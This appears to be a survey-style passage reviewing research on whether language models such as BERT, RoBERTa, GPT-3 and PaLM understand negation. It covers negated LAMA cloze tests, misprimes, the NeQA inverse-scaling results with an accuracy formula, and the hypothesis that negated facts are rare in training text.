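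The stricter measure can also miss errors, because a question may have several correct answers and LAMA checks only one at a time. If negation changed a model's answer about Kenya's diplomatic partners from Uganda to Tanzania, the measure would not count an error, even though the negated sentence would still be false. Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, therefore collected all the known wrong answers to each of 3,360 negated ConceptNet questions. They also left out relations for which a sentence and its negation can both be true, as with "Some adults are immature" and "Some adults are not immature". The top answer was a known wrong one in 9.57% of cases for BERT-base and 13.33% for BERT-large, and in 11.52% for RoBERTa-base and 15.72% for RoBERTa-large. The larger models do not necessarily handle "not" worse, since a model that has learned more facts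 also has more true answers to repeat when a question is negated.

### Misprimes

Kassner and Schütze thought the models predicted words that often occur with the subject, such as "religious" with "Quran", and mostly ignored the negation. To test the influence of association separately, they placed a misleading word, or "misprime", before an affirmative question. For "Talk? Birds can", BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of about 82% and "fly" 8%.

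They applied misprimes only to questions BERT-large had originally answered correctly. On the many-to-one relations, a random misprime reduced its accuracy from 100% to 77.9%, while a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly reduced it to 40.1%. With 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the misprime and the question, accuracy was still only 58.8%. The much smaller effect of random words suggests that the odd format alone does not explain the errors. A strong association could override a fact BERT had otherwise recalled, so it is plausible that association could override "not" as well. Petroni and colleagues had already warned that BERT's correct answers might come from words that occur together rather than from any understanding of the facts.

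### Is a negated cloze question fair?

"A beagle is a type of" has only a few good completions, whereas "A beagle is not a type of" has thousands. A model could divide 99% of its probability among true completions of the negated sentence, with less than 1% for each, and still have "dog" as its top answer at 1%. A test that scores only the top answer would count this model as wrong.

BERT-large sometimes gave most of its probability to words other than its top answer. When asked where Marcel Oopa did not die, its top answer was "Paris", with a probability of only 9%. But "Paris" had 10% in the affirmative version, so the negation hardly reduced it. Nor does a spread of probability across other words explain "dog" at 82% or "Plato" at 79%, which left little for the many true completions.

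The models also had no way to decline to answer. Kassner and Schütze call this a key problem with LAMA, because a person who found a question pointless could say so, while BERT must rank some word first. They considered treating a low probability as a sign that the model didn't know the answer, since answers to negated questions generally had somewhat lower probabilities. But no threshold separated valid answers to affirmative questions from invalid answers to negated ones, as the figures for birds show.

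Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object to the test sentences themselves. Someone looking at ostriches might say "Birds cannot fly" and mean only those birds, and someone else might say it to be contradicted. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but people may have less occasion to say it. In their view, a model that predicts "fly" may understand "cannot" and fail only to see that the question is about birds in general. This explanation is reasonable for "Birds cannot", and it fits BERT's better results on Ettinger's natural sentences, though other models did not share those results. It is less convincing for the Platonism example, because it is hard to think of a context that would make "Plato" three times as probable after "not".

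### Negation with a context

To remove the ambiguity, Gubelmann and Handschuh put the negation in one sentence and the blank in the next, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to". The first sentence rules out "draw", whatever the model has learned about printers. In the affirmative versions, Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible", so "draw" is a natural completion but not a required one. They measure how often the model repeats the verb.

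They made the test difficult by choosing the verbs separately for each model. RoBERTa-large's most probable completion of "Jessica is a printer and she likes to" was "draw", at 21%, so they gave it a prompt in which Jessica disliked drawing. They also used verbs that the model ranked lower. With 200 first names, 91 professions and 43 templates, their experiments used about 12 million sentences.

The best model was a version of RoBERTa-large trained further on over 300,000 Wikipedia sentences with negations. It repeated the verb in about 8% of negated cases and 52% of affirmative ones. With the same extra training, BERT-large repeated the most probable verbs in almost 40% of negated cases, but less probable verbs in only about 2%. DistilBERT showed no clear sensitivity to negation, and XLNet often filled the blank with punctuation unless it had received the extra training.

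A model could also score well by avoiding any verb it had just seen after a "not". Gubelmann and Handschuh checked for this by changing the person, as in "Unlike Peter, Cleopatra does like to". Both versions of RoBERTa-large then correctly repeated the activity Peter disliked in more than 85% of cases. They were less robust to interruptions, and the best model's error rate rose to about 30% when the sentence "Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining" came between the other two. Gubelmann and Handschuh still concluded that almost all the models were sensitive to negation and that the best one understood it.

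### A stricter version of the test

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of this experiment and found that much of the effect did not come from negation. The affirmative and negated prompts differed in more than negation, since the affirmative ones had "tries to" and "as often as possible" where the negated ones had "doesn't like to". Words like "really" also had a large influence. When the second sentence began "She likes to", BERT-large repeated the verb in 24.6% of affirmative cases and 3.3% of negated ones. When it began "She really does like to", the figures were 100% and 96.3%.

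A second flaw was that a model might not repeat the verb even when Jessica likes the activity. In that case, its failure to repeat the verb when she dislikes the activity is no evidence that it is sensitive to "not". Kletz and colleagues therefore kept only prompts whose affirmative version made the model repeat the verb, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to". They then changed one thing at a time and measured how often the model stopped repeating the verb. The table gives the results as percentages.

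| Change to the prompt | Should the verb change? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "isn't happy to" | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "doesn't like to" | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both negations | Preferably not | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very happy to" | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

The last row is a control that Shivagunde and colleagues' larger sets of sentences lacked. BERT-base changed its answer far more often for "very" than for either negation, so it fails this test. BERT-large's response to "isn't" is little evidence of sensitivity to negation, because "very" had almost the same effect. RoBERTa-base responded clearly to a negation in the first sentence, but hardly more to "isn't" than to "very".

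Only RoBERTa-large responded clearly more to each single negation than to either control. It also passed a further check that used names instead of pronouns, in which a negation about one person changed its prediction about that person much more often than its prediction about someone else. But it still repeated the forbidden verb in 17.2% of cases when the negation was in the first sentence and in 35.3% when it was in the second. It also changed its answer in 43.5% of cases with both negations, where repeating the verb would have been natural.

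RoBERTa-large is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that models of this period ignored "not". It could often use "not" to exclude something just stated in the prompt. But adding "not" to an isolated fact hardly affected how often it gave the answer that the negation made false. It gave the recorded answer to 15.48% of the original T-REx questions and 14.32% of the negated ones. Neither reply refutes the narrower claim that these models tended to ignore negation when recalling facts.

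The reason for the difference is less clear. Kletz and colleagues suggest that a stored fact may outweigh the negation, in which case RoBERTa-large would also fail if the negated fact appeared in a natural conversation. Gubelmann and Handschuh believe the problem is that people seldom write such sentences in isolation. If so, a suitable context should help. Both tests with context use invented people, whose hobbies a model cannot recall, so neither test can decide between the two explanations. Kassner and Schütze suspected a third factor, the rarity of negated sentences in training text. To investigate it, they trained a BERT model on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences.

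## Negated multiple-choice questions and model size, 2022 to 2023

BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2022 the largest language models had more than a thousand times as many. Large models did better than small ones on most tests, but on one set of negated multiple-choice questions, many models did worse as their size increased.

Yuhui Zhang and Zhengping Zhou of Stanford University won a third prize for their question set, NeQA, in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022 for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions and that 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, mainly because too few entries showed that the failure would matter in practice.

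### The questions

The contest version of NeQA had 300 questions, made by inserting "not" after "is" in questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version with 1,718 questions, of which 1,218 come from the negated LAMA facts of Kassner and Schütze: 594 from T-REx, 374 from Google-RE, 150 from ConceptNet and 100 from SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues took no more than 50 questions from each file. Because a file often covers a single relation, this limit prevents one awkward template from dominating the results as it could in negated LAMA.

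Each question has two options. For the LAMA facts, these are the recorded answer to the original question and the misleading word that Kassner and Schütze had used as a misprime. For example, "Child wants" has the recorded answer "love" and the misprime "marriage", so those are the options for "Child does not want?", and "marriage" counts as correct.

The other 500 questions come from OpenBookQA, and Zhang and colleagues used them to compare six kinds of negation.

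| What the negation changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Action verb | "cause" becomes "does not cause" |
| Linking verb | "is" becomes "isn't" |
| Modal verb | "can" becomes "can't" |
| Conjunction | "because" becomes "not because" |
| Prefix | "able" becomes "unable" |
| Instruction | the prompt adds "choose the wrong answer" |

In each negated question, the original correct answer becomes the wrong option, and a randomly chosen wrong answer from the original becomes the correct one. Pushing on a pedal is an example of force, so for "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of" the correct option is "speed". The added instruction is a different kind of test from the rest because it leaves the factual question unchanged.

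Offering only two options avoids the problem of cloze questions having too many true completions, but the correct option is often absurd. The options for "Birds cannot" are "fly" and "ulster", and those for "The capital of Azerbaijan is not" are "baku" and "kidnapped". Nobody would write the resulting sentences, but a person would easily choose the right option. A few questions are faulty. One asks what Maurice Joly was not by profession, with the options "barrister" and "lawyer", and the listed answer is "barrister". A barrister is a kind of lawyer, so knowing that Joly was a lawyer is not enough to determine whether he was a barrister.

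Faults like this seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues report that the contest's organisers had crowdworkers answer 50 random questions, and that the answers matched all the labels. McKenzie and colleagues report 98.0% agreement for the contest version, with workers who could search the internet. But 50 questions is a small sample. Even if 6% of the labels were wrong, a sample that size would have about a 1 in 22 chance of containing no wrong labels.

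A question can also be flawed even when people agree with its label. In a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first winners, a reader objected to the sample question, which asks whether a cat with a below-average temperature "isn't in" danger or safe ranges, because the answer depends on how far the temperature has dropped. Still, a small number of doubtful questions cannot push a model's score far below 50%.

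### Choosing 100 questions

Zhang and colleagues based their main results on only 100 of the 1,718 questions. They picked out 944 questions where larger models clearly did better than smaller ones on the original version, then drew 100 of these at random. They left out all the questions from Google-RE and SQuAD. On those, larger GPT-3 models were not strongly better than smaller ones at the original versions, nor much worse at the negated ones. They say they did this to make the trend more obvious.

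This selection makes any fall in accuracy on negated questions steeper than it would be on the whole set, especially as the results on negated questions influenced the choice of sources. The figures therefore cannot show how much accuracy larger models lose on negated questions in general. However, the selection alone would not cause a fall, because a model that understood "not" would also improve on the negated versions of these questions, which require the same facts. The omitted sources suggest that accuracy on negated questions falls only where accuracy on the original ones rises.

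With only 100 questions, small differences between scores may be due to chance. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so chance could easily move its score by up to 10 points in either direction. A drop from 54% to 47% could therefore be chance, while a drop from 54% to 33% is too large to dismiss that way.

### Results for GPT-3 and its successors

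The prompt introduced multiple-choice questions about common sense, gave the question and its options, labelled A and B, and ended with "Answer:". Zhang and colleagues took the letter to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. They tested this prompt alone and with a hint to choose the wrong answer to the original question if the question contained a negation. They also tried adding a few solved examples, either with just the answers or with the reasoning that led to them. When the examples included reasoning, the model also wrote out its own before answering.

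The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ten OpenAI models. The first four are the original GPT-3 base models, and the other six received post-training.

| Model | No help | Hint | Examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (350 million parameters) | 54 | 55 | 51 | 48 |
| babbage (1.3 billion) | 54 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
| curie (6.7 billion) | 36 | 35 | 51 | 53 |
| davinci (175 billion) | 33 | 51 | 22 | 65 |
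| text-ada-001 | 61 | 54 | 52 | 34 |
| text-babbage-001 | 53 | 51 | 44 | 45 |
| text-curie-001 | 48 | 48 | 45 | 47 |
| text-davinci-001 | 31 | 49 | 9 | 89 |
| text-davinci-002 | 56 | 88 | 79 | 98 |
| text-davinci-003 | 71 | 86 | 80 | 98 |

Without help, the base models' accuracy fell from 54% for the smallest to 33% for the largest. The smallest models did about as well as chance, while the largest picked the answer to the original, un-negated question two times out of three.

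The models with post-training show the same fall from text-ada-001 to text-davinci-001, then recover to 71% with text-davinci-003. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern U-shaped scaling, but the recovery may have little to do with size. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, one for code, and then used reinforcement learning to turn it into text-davinci-003. The right-hand side of the U therefore compares models trained in different ways, and possibly of different sizes, since OpenAI did not disclose how large they were.

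Results for two other developers' models were weaker. As model size increased, accuracy without help fell from 44% to 38% for Cohere's models and from 59% to 49% for AI21's Jurassic models. Zhang and colleagues count both as inverse scaling. With 100 questions, either drop could be due to chance, and the two largest Jurassic models may have been guessing.

Prompt examples that gave only the answers made some models far less accurate. Text-davinci-001 dropped from 31% to 9%, and Cohere's two largest models dropped from 38% to 8%. Scores this low cannot come from guessing, so these models must have chosen the answer to the original question almost every time, even though every example showed a negated question with its correct answer.

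Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format from examples rather than the relation between question and answer, and so give the same answers as they would without them. The drop from 31% to 9% does not quite fit this explanation, because the model must have changed at least 22 answers. A better version of the idea is that the examples helped the model use the letters A and B correctly, and so give its answer to the original question more reliably.

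Written reasoning had the opposite effect. The examples showed the model how to restate the question without the negation, answer that, and then "take the other answer". Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both reached 98% this way. This is strong evidence that they knew the facts and could reverse an answer, but weaker evidence that they understood "not", because every question in the test was negated and reversing the answer was always right. The test would need some affirmative questions to rule out that the models were applying the procedure blindly. The same caveat applies to the hint, which raised text-davinci-002 from 56% to 88%.

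Zhang and colleagues also varied the questions, using the GPT-3 base models without help. For "Apple is not made by", it made little difference whether the alternative to the original answer was a plausible one such as "Microsoft" or a random word such as "China". Placing the original answer before the question, as in "Apple? iPhone is not made by", made performance decline more steeply with model size.

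Negative prefixes and negated modal verbs such as "cannot" produced no clear decline. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because these forms replace a word instead of adding "not". That can't fully explain when models ignore a negation, since BERT had completed "Birds cannot" with "fly".

### Other model families

The contest was for tasks that larger models do worse on, and entrants had to submit results for GPT-3. This favoured tasks that happened to show the pattern on models entrants could try, so the organisers also tested each task on private models that entrants could not have used. McKenzie and colleagues report the results by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which they consider a better guide to performance than the number of parameters.

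Small models again answered about half of the 300 contest questions correctly. Above about 10²² training operations, accuracy fell below half for many families, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all of Anthropic's research models. GPT-3's accuracy dropped near the same point in Zhang and colleagues' test; by a later estimate, training curie took 1.2 × 10²² operations. The two sets of questions differ, so the agreement is only rough, but the decline in models the entrants had never seen is better evidence than the results on the 100 selected questions.

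Some of Anthropic's models had post-training on human preferences, and these also fell below half. Post-training as developers practised it in 2022 was therefore not enough to prevent the failure. However, the organisers gave these models the plain prompt rather than the dialogue format used in their post-training, which may have affected the results.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points during training. On NeQA, accuracy declined as training went on, for models of every size. Each model's size stayed fixed while the amount of text it had learned from grew, which suggests that more training alone can make a model do worse on these questions. Solved examples did not help here either, and made the larger Anthropic models worse.

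Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, was the largest model in the comparison. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of it with the contest's questions and prompts. The table gives their results in per cent. The prompts for the two lower rows include the same single example, once with only its answer and once with reasoning.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
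|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| One example with reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Wei and colleagues classify the top row as U-shaped because accuracy recovers from 29.0% to 40.0% at the largest size. On 300 questions, a rise of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But only the largest model shows this recovery, and it still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. McKenzie and colleagues note that it also did worse than the smallest PaLM model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a U shape does not mean a task is solved.

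NeQA's label also depended on a single figure. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei had accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's results on NeQA and another task. With the wrong figure, 44.8%, NeQA would show a gentle decline from 8 billion parameters onwards and no recovery. Correcting the figure changed the label from inverse scaling to U-shaped scaling.

PaLM's results with examples were better than GPT-3's. One example raised the largest model's accuracy to 61.7%, but this result depended on the example. When Wei and colleagues used a different, randomly chosen example for each question, the same model scored 52.7%. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 89.0% and increased with model size from 8 billion parameters upwards.

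### Why better models do worse

Wei and colleagues proposed that tasks like NeQA contain a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In NeQA, the easier task is to answer the question as if it had no negation. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easier task, which gives them the wrong answer. Large enough models can do the real one. Wei and colleagues called this explanation speculative and did not test it.

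Zhang and colleagues expressed a similar idea as a formula. In it, t₁ is a model's accuracy on the original questions, and s₂ is the probability that the model treats a negated question differently from the original. With two options, this means choosing the other option.

There are two ways to get a negated question right. The model can know the answer to the original question and switch to the other option, which has the probability t₁s₂. Or it can be wrong about the original question and repeat its answer, which the negation happens to make correct. This has the probability (1 − t₁)(1 − s₂). Its accuracy on negated questions, t, is the sum:

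t = t₁s₂ + (1 − t₁)(1 − s₂).

If a model always ignores "not", then s₂ = 0 and the formula reduces to t = 1 − t₁. Such a model gets 40% of the negated questions right if it answers 60% of the original ones correctly, but 10% if it answers 90% of the originals correctly. If a model has t₁ = 0.95 and switches its answer in 90% of cases, then t = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

The formula can also take the form

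t = ½ + 2(t₁ − ½)(s₂ − ½),

which makes the turning point easier to see. For a model that knows more than half of the answers, accuracy on negated questions is below half as long as it switches less than half the time, and above half once it switches more often. At s₂ = ½, the score is exactly half, however much the model knows. A U shape appears if knowledge grows steadily with size while s₂ stays near zero for a long time and then rises.

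Davinci scored lower than ada on the negated questions (33% against 54%) but higher on the original versions of the same 100 questions (76% against 44%), so its lower score does not mean that it knew less. It was better at finding the answer to the original question and mostly gave that answer to the negated one too, which explains why better models got worse results.

Another reader of the prize announcement had suggested the reverse, that small models understand negation and larger ones have learned to disregard it because it is unusual in quizzes. The results for the original questions are evidence against this. A small model that understood both the question and the negation would do well on both versions, but ada's scores of 44% and 54% look like guessing on both.

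The rise in t₁ probably reflects more than added knowledge. Ada scored 44% on a set that includes questions as easy as whether birds can "fly" or "ulster", yet BERT, which has about the same number of parameters, completed "Birds can" with "fly". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models cannot handle the multiple-choice format. So part of the rise may come from larger models being better at matching an answer to its letter.

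### Testing the formula

Zhang and colleagues measured s₂ indirectly, by showing each model a sentence and its negation, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asking whether the two were the same or different. They set s₂ = (t₂ − 0.5) / 0.5, where t₂ is the model's accuracy on this comparison, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

The paper's published figures can be used to check the formula for each model, although the paper does not include this comparison. In the table, s₂ is set to 0 wherever t₂ is below one half, because a probability cannot be negative. The last two columns show the formula's prediction and the accuracy on negated questions without help.

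| Model | t₁ | t₂ | s₂ | Predicted t | Observed t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| babbage | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| curie | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| davinci | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| text-babbage-001 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
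| text-davinci-001 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The formula correctly predicts a fall for the GPT-3 base models and a fall followed by a recovery for the others. For seven of the ten models, the prediction is within 0.07 of the result, but only curie and davinci are real successes. The other five were close to guessing on the original questions, and for such models the formula gives a value near one half whatever s₂ is.

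The formula predicts the performance of the three most capable models poorly. It underestimates text-davinci-001 and overestimates its successors, by 0.29 for text-davinci-002 and 0.22 for text-davinci-003. These errors are several times the standard error of 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues say the formula is meant only to explain whether accuracy rises, falls or does both, not to predict exact performance. It succeeds at this, but the size of its errors is still some evidence of what the comparison of sentences measures.

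From the scores alone, we can calculate that text-davinci-003 repeated its answer on between 24 and 34 of the 100 pairs. It answered 95 of the original questions and 71 of the negated ones correctly. It got exactly one version right whenever it repeated its answer, and both right or both wrong whenever it switched. Since it missed only 5 original questions, it got both versions wrong at most 5 times. By the same reasoning, text-davinci-002 repeated its answer on between 38 and 50 pairs.

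The answer-change rate, the measure used for the earlier tests, was 66 to 76% for text-davinci-003 and 50 to 62% for text-davinci-002, counting all pairs. Yet these models had called 99% and 95% of the sentence pairs different, respectively. A model can evidently recognise that two sentences differ without using the difference to answer a question. The comparison was also very easy, because the two sentences are visibly different whatever "not" means. In the prompts that the paper shows, "different" is always the correct answer, so a model inclined to say "different" would get full marks.

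Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a hint in the prompt stating that negated sentences differ from the original ones. Text-davinci-001 then got 94% of the comparisons right, which gives s₂ = 0.88 and a predicted accuracy of 0.79 on negated questions. Its actual accuracy on those questions with the hint was 0.49. The prediction is loose because the two prompts are worded differently, but the model again distinguished the sentences much more reliably than it changed its answers.

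The claim that s₂ rises suddenly at a certain size has less support. Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy on the comparison as an S-shaped curve with a sharp transition. Without the extra sentence in the prompt, the four GPT-3 base models scored 49%, 50%, 22% and 53%, which do not form an S-shaped curve. In the other family, accuracy jumps between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but OpenAI also changed the training between those models. The only jump that plausibly comes from size alone, from 46% for curie to 83% for davinci, occurs when the prompt reveals the answer.

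PaLM's score does not further test the formula, because Wei and colleagues did not report the model's accuracy on the original questions. A score of 40% could come from a model that answers nearly all the original questions correctly and switches its answer on somewhat less than half of the negated versions, or from one that answers fewer correctly and almost never switches.

All these models date from 2020 to 2022, and developers have since replaced them, so their scores are no guide to how well current models handle negated questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models on NeQA but varied the length of their reasoning rather than their size. It found that the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed roughly level as they reasoned for longer.

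The formula describes the effect of a low s₂, but not why s₂ was so low in models trained on hundreds of billions of words. Zhang and colleagues point to the scarcity of negated sentences in training text, and they varied how scarce those sentences were in an experiment with small GPT-2 models.

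## Is the rarity of negated facts the cause?

Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are too rare in training text, as do Zhang and colleagues. The word "not" is common, but sentences that deny a particular false fact, such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain", seem to be rare, because writers seldom deny something that nobody believes.

The rarity of negated facts could matter in two ways. First, a model whose training text contains no denial about the capital of Spain has no example to copy when it completes "The capital of Spain is not". That alone should not make it answer "Madrid", because it could infer from the affirmative fact that "Madrid" is wrong. Second, the training text may contain too few denials of any fact for the model to learn this kind of inference. More text can't fully solve the first problem, because Spain has thousands of towns and cities besides its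 capital, and nobody will write a denial for each of them. A model therefore has to learn a general rule, and the hypothesis is that its training text contains too few examples for it to do so.

### What counts of negation measure

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, used a program to find negations in several large collections of English text.

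| Text | Sentences with a negation (%) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.69 |
| OntoNotes, a mixed collection | 17.14 |
| Book reviews | 22.64 |
| Spoken conversations | 27.43 |
| Books | 28.45 |
| Film reviews | 28.97 |
| Written conversations | 29.92 |

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, which contain many negated sentences. The sample of 50,000 Wikipedia pages alone has about 238,000.

These figures count negation words rather than negated facts, so a sentence such as "Toshiba has produced a fuel cell with no moving parts" counts as much as one about Paris and Spain. Some negation words do not negate anything. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) describes a collection of customer-service tweets in which 247 of the 2,921 negation words were of this kind.

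These counts do not show how often people deny particular facts. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) write in *Say What You Mean!* that text rarely mentions negative knowledge such as "lions don't live in the ocean", but the figures they cite are also percentages of sentences that contain a negation. It is plausible that negated facts are rare, but these figures do not establish it.

The main reason to believe that negated facts are rare is reporting bias, the tendency of people not to state obvious facts. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a paper on what language models learn about colour, traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Picture captions, for example, describe what is in the picture and not what is missing. In SNLI, a dataset based on captions, Hossain and colleagues found a negation in only 1.19%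 of sentences.

People tend to write denials of claims that others believe, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so the denied word is often closely associated with the subject. Such text could teach a model to expect an associated word after "not". If so, more text of the same kind would not necessarily help.

### A corpus in which half the sentences are negated

Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, to see what happens when negation is not rare. The sentences had the form "x is good" or "x is not bad", where x was one of 200 invented subjects, and used 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites. The subjects belonged to ten groups of 20, and all the subjects in a group had the same properties.

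The training data included every true sentence, affirmative and negated, for 140 subjects. For each of the other 60, it included only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the researchers kept the rest for the test. If the training data described a subject as good, BERT should have been able to infer that the subject was not bad. Each subject had ten true sentences of each kind, so there were 3,400 different sentences for training and 600 for the test.

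BERT's accuracy was 0.9 on the training sentences but 0.2 on the unseen ones, with no difference between affirmative and negated sentences. Kassner and Schütze then trained it to classify sentences as true or false, where each false sentence was a true one with "not" added or removed. After this training, BERT classified all the sentences correctly, including the unseen ones.

BERT failed even though half of its training sentences were negated, which counts against rarity as the whole cause. But rarity can still be part of the cause. BERT learned the negated sentences it had read just as well as the affirmative ones, so its problem was with sentences it had to infer. On this account, the failure requires both rarity and poor inference, because a model could avoid it either by inferring denials from facts or by having read every denial.

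The figure of 0.2 is uncertain, because Kassner and Schütze write in an appendix that accuracy on the unseen sentences levelled off at around 0.5. That is no better than guessing, since half of the adjectives are correct for any given sentence. An accuracy of 0.5 would suggest that BERT had learned nothing about the missing sentences, while 0.2 would suggest that it tended to choose wrong adjectives, for example by completing "x is not" with "good" after training on "x is good". This would be the same mistake as completing "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", and it would fit Kassner and Schütze's view that BERT relies on the most similar sentences in its training text, which for a negated sentence may be affirmative.

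Another weakness of the experiment as a test of negation is that BERT did equally badly on unseen affirmative sentences, so its difficulty was not specific to "not". It also failed to use the groups, though it could have completed "x is not" by copying what it had read about other subjects with the same properties, without any grasp of opposites. A model that reads 3,400 short sentences repeatedly can do well in training by memorising them. Natural text is too large and varied to memorise, so BERT might learn rules from it that it did not need to learn here.

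BERT's perfect score after true/false training shows that it can learn the distinction. It had lacked a suitable training signal, since ordinary text has no labels marking sentences as false. However, judging a sentence is a different task from completing one, and Kassner and Schütze do not report whether the retrained model also filled in the blanks correctly.

### Adding a few negated sentences

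Zhang and colleagues varied the share of negated sentences in the training text. They used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. After most of the sentences, they added "This does suggest it is good" or "This does suggest it is bad", depending on the label. After a small share, they added a sentence with "does not suggest" instead. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on this text and tested whether the models could complete both kinds of sentence.

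After one pass through the text, with 0.01% of its sentences negated, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the negated sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy on these sentences fell with model size and then rose, and at 1% it rose throughout. Three passes had a similar effect to more negation. Accuracy then fell and rose with size at 0.01%, and rose throughout at 0.1%. Larger models always did better on the affirmative sentences.

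SST-2 has about 70,000 sentences, so the three shares correspond to roughly 7, 70 and 700 negated examples. The experiment shows that having too few negated examples can cause inverse scaling and that adding a modest number can remove it.

Even the largest share, 1%, is far below the 8.69% of Wikipedia sentences that contain a negation. If the frequency of negation words were the deciding factor, ordinary text would contain more than enough of them. The simulation therefore supports the rarity hypothesis only if the relevant examples are denials of facts, and it is unknown how often those occur.

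Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the way training works. Training reduces a model's average loss, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If p is the share of negated sentences, and A and N are the average losses on affirmative and negated sentences of similar length, the overall loss is

L = (1 − p)A + pN.

At p = 0.01, reducing A by 0.1 lowers the overall loss by 0.099, while reducing N by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.001. Training therefore improves performance on affirmative sentences first. Negated sentences start to matter once there is little left to gain on the affirmative ones. Zhang and colleagues present this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

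GPT-2 managed with 1% negated sentences when BERT had failed with 50%, but GPT-2 had an easier task. The review was in the prompt, every added sentence had the same wording, and there were only two possible answers. BERT had to recall a fact from its training and infer the opposite form. RoBERTa-large had shown a similar difference between stated and stored facts. GPT-2 had also already been trained on ordinary text, while the BERT model had been trained only on the experiment's artificial data. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the amount of negation matters, but weaker evidence about factual recall.

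### How performance changes during pre-training

The Allen Institute for AI released its model OLMo 2 along with versions saved during pre-training. Zhou and colleagues used these versions to track how often the model preferred the true completion as pre-training progressed. On negated prompts, this rate fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. The finished model preferred the true completion for 54.0% of the negated prompts and 96.3% of the affirmative ones.

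The early fall shows that OLMo 2 went through a period in which it favoured the answer to the affirmative prompt even after "not". It recovered only partly, to a final score of 54.0%. That score alone looks much like guessing, but a model that guessed throughout would have stayed near 50%, without the early fall.

This curve fits Zhang and colleagues' account of training, in which a model learns affirmative sentences first and negated ones later. It also fits the idea that associations between words form early and are hard to override. The levelling off is harder to explain by a shortage of examples alone, since training kept supplying new negated sentences. But progress from such rare examples might have been very slow.

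The logit shift rate, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the model's scores in the right direction, distinguishes the explanations better. Zhou and colleagues report that OLMo 2 was sensitive to negation early in training and that the finished model's rate was 97.8%. The model had evidently seen enough negation to learn roughly what "not" does, but rarity could still explain why the effect was often too weak to change the answer.

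Some other models do not show the same curve. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on NeQA at eight points during training and found no clear pattern. They note that the decline McKenzie and colleagues found in Anthropic's models began at 13 billion parameters, just above the size of the largest Pythia model. The lack of a pattern is weak evidence against the OLMo 2 result, because small models often fail at NeQA's multiple-choice format.

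### Facts that models can judge but not state

If models know only what text states explicitly, they should be bad at recognising that lions do not live in the ocean. Chen and colleagues tested this with 4,000 common-sense statements, half true and half false. In one task, the model answered yes or no to a question such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, it had to write a true sentence from keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean", which required a negation if the keywords came from a false statement.

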